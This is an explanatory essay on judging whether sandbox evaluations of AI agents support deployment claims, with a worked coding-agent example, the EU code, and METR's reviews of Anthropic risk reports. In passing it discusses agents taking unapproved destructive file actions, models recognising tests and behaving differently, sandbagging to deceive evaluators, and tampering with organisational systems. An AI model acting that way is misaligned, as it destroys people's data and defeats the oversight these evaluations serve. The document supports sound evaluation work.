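Singh and colleagues grade each kind of evidence as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and turn their weakest-link rule into a formula. For a claim D about deployment:

L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D)

Here e(d) is the grade of one kind of evidence. Rel(D) is the set of kinds the claim needs, meaning that a failure in any one would invalidate the argument. Unclear evidence counts as absent.

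One of their examples concerns agents tested on WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, which gives agents simulated tools that remember earlier actions. Suppose a developer concludes from a high success rate that the agent will be safe with people's real accounts. If the tests left out hidden malicious instructions and irreversible actions, the grades would be:

| Evidence needed for the claim | Grade |
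|---|---|
| Complete records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong |
| Behavior under hidden malicious instructions | Weak |
| Whether consequences match those on real accounts | Weak |
| Whether permission checks would contain the agent on real accounts | Absent |

Support for the claim as a whole is therefore graded absent. Running more tasks or keeping better records would not change that. A narrower claim, that the agent completes these tasks with the sandbox's own tools and permissions, is still supported because it doesn't depend on what happens to real accounts.

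The minimum rule keeps good evidence on one point from hiding missing evidence on another, as it could in an average. If strong counts as 3 and absent as 0, the average of the grades above is 1.6. Five more strong grades on other points would raise it to 2.3, even though nobody had checked the permissions. Under the minimum rule, the grade rises only when the weakest evidence improves, and if several kinds tie for weakest, all of them have to improve.

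The result is an upper limit on the true support for the claim. If a claim needs three independent pieces of evidence and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is 51%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even a full set of strong grades doesn't prove that the combined evidence is sufficient.

The minimum rule is too strict when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden tendency to act against their developers' intentions across most situations. Two of its four arguments support a rating of "unlikely" and two support "somewhat unlikely", so the minimum rule would give "somewhat unlikely". A stronger conclusion would be justified if the arguments could fail only for unrelated reasons, because all four would have to be wrong at once. But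 they may not be that independent, since one relies on the alignment assessment of the current models and another on experience with earlier ones, and both would be weaker if models behave better when they recognize a test.

Evaluators must therefore decide which kinds of evidence are necessary before they apply the rule. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each decision and forbid dropping a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient. Such an omission is probably the easiest way to inflate a verdict, since all the remaining grades can still be accurate.

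### Keeping the grades separate

NASA now assesses eleven factors separately instead of using the single lowest score, as its first standard did. Engineers can show the factors side by side in a bar chart or radar plot. Five concern the simulation itself: the origin of its data, its verification, its validation, the technical review of its development, and how its developers managed the work. The other six concern a particular use of the simulation, including the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to changes.

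The main argument against merging the grades is that a single grade discards information the decision maker needs. Suppose two companies each have a sandbox rated weak. One sandbox has a faulty grader that its owner could fix in a week, so that company should wait for the fix. The other simulates a new kind of work for which no comparator exists, so that company needs a different plan.

NASA's division into two groups, introduced in 2024, is also useful for AI sandboxes. A team can assess its mock company once, but it has to reconsider the inputs and the uncertainty each time someone uses the mock company to answer a new question.

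Developers can use both approaches. Singh and colleagues keep the separate grades and use the minimum only to limit what a reader may conclude. For the invented coding agent, the company wants to claim that unapproved destructive actions will occur in at most 0.5% of real tasks. Its profile might look like this:

| Evidence | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and scaffold | Same as in the planned release | Strong |
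| Tasks and tools | Passed every check | Strong |
| Grader | People confirmed all six flagged runs, and the grader caught all 20 staged violations | Moderate |
| Number of runs | 3,000 | Moderate |
| Similarity to deployment | Shorter tasks, and tools that almost never fail | Weak |
| Recognition of tests | The agent's reasoning rarely mentions a test, but nobody has run an experiment | Weak |
| Agreement with an earlier deployment | The sandbox rate was a third of the real one | Weak |

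The grader rates only moderate because 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with missing about 15% of violations. Three grades tie for weakest, so improving the simulated tools alone would not raise the overall grade. The company could also change the argument by measuring the rate directly in a large supervised pilot. The claim would then depend on how closely the pilot resembles the full release, and no longer on how closely the sandbox resembles real work or how the agent behaves in tests.

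### The charge of false precision

Singh and colleagues grade in words because they think the evidence rarely supports the precision that numbers would imply. Grades in words can also imply too much precision. Nobody has measured the distance between "weak" and "moderate", and two assessors may grade the same evidence differently, yet a neat table of grades can look like a measurement.

The minimum rule avoids part of this problem. Averaging grades makes sense only if the steps between them are equal, while finding the lowest grade requires only that they can be ranked. But the rule still compares grades across different kinds of evidence. That works only if weak evidence about the grader is about as serious as weak evidence about test recognition, which may not be true for a given decision.

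Each grade in this scheme is shorthand for a written criterion that a reader can check. "Strong" requires documented measurements and records that others can review. "Moderate" means that the capability is documented and plausible but the validation or the records are incomplete. "Weak" covers partial or indirect evidence. Singh and colleagues describe the overall grade as a policy for deciding which claims to allow, not as a probability of safety.

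That is a good defense of the grades as a checklist, but it doesn't show that grades for different kinds of evidence are comparable. A company can reduce the problem by having two people grade the evidence independently and publishing any disagreements. It can also check whether moving one grade by one level would change the decision. If it would, the decision depends on someone's judgment, and the company should say whose. The company should also report numbers where they exist, because a decision maker learns more from "a third of the real rate" than from "weak".

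### What to do when the evidence falls short

A developer whose evidence is too weak for its claim has five options, and it can combine them:

- Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. The coding company could claim only that its agent has a low rate on short tasks with reliable tools. This is honest but may no longer answer the question it started with.
- Give the sandbox result less weight and rely more on other evidence that could expose its errors, such as a pilot.
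- Collect better evidence, starting with the lowest grades.
- Restrict the deployment or release the agent in stages, so that a wrong decision does less harm.
- Withhold the verdict. The developer then states that the sandbox can't answer the question, which is different from finding that the agent is unsafe. It should also decide beforehand what happens in that case, because a deadline may otherwise turn "we don't know" into a release.

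Restrictions need their own evidence. Singh and colleagues discuss guards, such as a program that blocks dangerous actions whatever the AI system decides. A tested guard can remove the need to prove that the system itself is safe, but adding one doesn't automatically raise any grade. If the guard relies on the same faulty information as the system, both can fail at the same moment. For instance, a guard that relies on the coding agent's report of whether a file has a backup would repeat the agent's mistake, which it would avoid by checking the backup server.

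### The coding agent's verdict

On sandbox results alone, the new coding agent passes because its rate was 0.2% and the upper end of the interval, 0.44%, is below the 0.5% limit.

The company's experience with the previous version gives it a reason for doubt. That version had a rate of 0.3% in the sandbox, and its logs first appeared to show 0.45% in real use. But the logs recorded only deleted files. When engineers went back through 20,000 real tasks and included overwritten files, as the sandbox's grader already did, they found 180 tasks with a destructive action, or 0.9%. If the sandbox understates the new version's rate by the same factor, the real rate is:

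0.2% × (0.9% ÷ 0.3%) = 0.6%

With 40,000 tasks a week, that is 240 tasks with a destructive action, and the company's limit is 200.

One earlier pair of rates is weak support for this correction. The previous version's sandbox rate came from only 9 events in 3,000 runs, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 because of chance alone. The new version's rate rests on only 6 events. With both sources of chance included, the corrected rate could be roughly 0.2% to 1.7%.

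A single pair also can't show how much the ratio changes from one version to the next. The new agent might handle failed commands better than the old one, which would lower the ratio, or recognize tests more often, which could raise it. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, such a correction made some predictions worse, even between successive models.

The company also doesn't know whether to multiply or add. The previous version's real rate was three times its sandbox rate, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Adding 0.6 points to the new version's 0.2% gives 0.8%, or 320 tasks a week. The company would need data from several earlier versions to tell which correction works better.

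It would still be wrong to ignore the comparison, because it is the company's only evidence about how sandbox rates relate to real ones, and both corrections put the new agent over the limit. The agent meets the limit only if the sandbox understates its rate by a factor of less than 2.5, and nothing the company has found supports that assumption.

The company therefore looks for a restriction that would be adequate even if the real rate were 1.7%. It considers a gate, a program that recognizes commands that delete or overwrite files and asks an engineer to approve them. To bring 1.7% under 0.5%, the gate would have to catch at least 71% of destructive actions. The company tests the gate on the 180 tasks from the previous version's logs. The gate catches the destructive action in 162 of them, or 90%, with an interval of about 85% to 94%. If the real rate is 0.6%, the best estimate, and the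 gate catches 90%, about 24 tasks a week would still include an unapproved destructive action. If the real rate is 1.7% and the gate catches only 85%, there would be about 100 such tasks a week, half the limit.

This calculation assumes that the new agent destroys files in the same ways as the old one, and that engineers read the requests before approving them. The company can check both during the release. It writes down this verdict:

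> The sandbox results do not support releasing this version of the agent to our own engineers, with the listed tools and without approval, under a limit of 0.5%. Our best estimate of the real rate is 0.6%, but the support for it is weak, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.2% to 1.7%. The evidence supports a 12-week release if the gate requires approval for commands that delete or overwrite files. This verdict does not cover irreversible losses, customers' data or live services.

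The company also decides now what would justify removing the gate. It will draw 10,000 tasks at random from the first four weeks and count every destructive action the agent attempted, whether or not the gate stopped it. The agent passes if there are 36 or fewer, which would put the upper end of the interval below 0.5%. An agent with a real rate of 0.6% would almost never pass, and one with a rate of 0.3% would pass about 88% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.4% would fail about 70% of the time even though it meets the limit, so the company might want a larger sample.

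### What goes into a credibility report

For a sandbox, the credibility report that concludes the FDA's procedure could contain:

1. The question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, with the reason for each rating.
2. The exact versions of the agent, sandbox and grader.
3. The acceptance criteria, when the developer set them, and any later changes.
4. The results of verification, including the grader's error rates.
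5. The comparator, how much data it contains, and the domain of validation.
6. What the developer did to find out whether the agent recognized tests and behaved differently.
7. The result, with its uncertainty from chance stated separately from other doubts.
8. The grade for each kind of evidence, with the weakest identified.
9. The verdict, who made it, and what would end its validity.

Singh and colleagues suggest wording the central claim by first naming the sandbox, the assumptions, the interventions and how evaluators measured the result, then describing what the system did in the cases they ran. The suggested wording adds that this supports a conclusion about deployment only as far as the assumptions are justified. This separates the observation from the prediction, so a reader who doubts one assumption can see what depends on it.

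The developer also has to keep the underlying records. Reviewers need the sandbox's configuration to tell whether a better score reflects a better agent or a change in the software, and they need the results of individual cases to recalculate the uncertainty. Singh and colleagues point out that leaving out failed cases can change what a result appears to cover, even if every remaining log is authentic.

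Other people may later use the result for a purpose its authors never considered. NASA's standard has a safeguard against this: engineers must keep a simulation within its limits of operation or attach a warning to the results. The warning identifies the type of limit they may have exceeded, says by how much, and assesses the consequences for the results. Suppose another team at the coding company wants to cite the 0.2% rate for an agent that will work on 300-step tasks. The label might read:

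> This verdict is being used outside its validated conditions. The task exceeds the length limit, with 300 steps compared with about 20 in the sandbox. The real rate per task is probably higher, by an unknown amount. If the risk per step stayed constant, it would be about 3%.

Such a label is most useful when people include it every time they repeat the number. The most important line on a label for the Crater analysis of Columbia's foam strike would have been the size of the foam.

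### What the EU's code asks of evaluations

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes some of these practices part of regulation. Its chapter on safety and security calls for developers to evaluate the most capable models with scientific rigor, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

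Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test, which requires enough runs and controls for confounding factors. External validity means that the result can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real setting, and how varied it is. The code also asks developers to minimize the risk that a test draws out too little of a model's ability and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging.

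The code's definition of external validity is close to what engineers call credibility, but its standard of proof is looser. It sets no required level of agreement with real outcomes, and a list of differences between the sandbox and deployment, though useful, doesn't show how much any of them matters. A developer could apparently satisfy this part of the code with good documentation and no comparator, which NASA would not accept as validation above Level 1.

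### When a verdict expires

Under the code, developers should update their report on a model when they have reason to think their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, changes in how people use it, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations. Developers should generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

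The coding company's verdict would end with any of these changes:

| Change | Why the old verdict may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| A new model version | It may fail in different ways and recognize different tests |
| A new scaffold | A different memory or set of instructions can change which steps the agent takes |
| New tools or permissions | The agent can reach files or services that the sandbox never included |
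| New users | Contractors may write vaguer requests or approve commands without reading them |
| Changed safeguards | The calculation depends on a gate that catches most destructive commands |

How much the company has to repeat depends on what changed. If it only replaces the gate, it can run the new gate on the 180 logged tasks and keep the estimate for the agent. If the model changes, the company has to repeat nearly everything, because even the ratio between sandbox and real rates came from an older version. An outside supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the contract should fix the version or require the supplier to give notice of changes.

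Some developers try to define in advance which changes would leave a verdict valid. According to METR's review, Anthropic argued in a 2025 report on two of its models that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This saves work when a new model is only slightly different, but someone still has to show that each new model is within the scope, using tests that are also credible.

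Other developers might reassess on a fixed schedule. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. One reason to agree is that companies use models internally before releasing them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. An assessment at public release would have come too late for that use.

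The same article describes a verdict that changed on renewal, about the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems would tamper with them or with the organization's decisions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February 2026, then raised the rating to "low" in August and attributed the change to the security incidents involving its models.

### An outside review of a developer's verdict

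Developers usually judge the credibility of their own tests, but outside groups have begun to review those judgments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines Anthropic's August report, in which the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

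The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt is serious, because a method that concludes "low" regardless of the actual risk provides no evidence. Suppose an assessment concludes "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A conclusion of "low" then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.5.

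The review also shows which evidence the verdict depends on. If limited capability is enough to keep the risk low, the verdict can stand for now despite weak evidence about alignment. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will depend on the safeguards and the alignment evidence that the reviewers found less convincing. The verdict could therefore expire with the next large increase in capability, even if nothing else changes.

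Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples that the public version left out, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

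In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish this. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

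METR had much more access for a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as AI progress moving twice as fast as it did before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had said in August that the models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before.

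Greater access made this review harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

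Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. Publishing the evidence would let developers copy safety practices that work elsewhere, let independent scientists join the debate over standards, and let everyone judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly to the company. Cotra considers most of the developers' current safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra accepts that the need to protect trade secrets rules out complete transparency.
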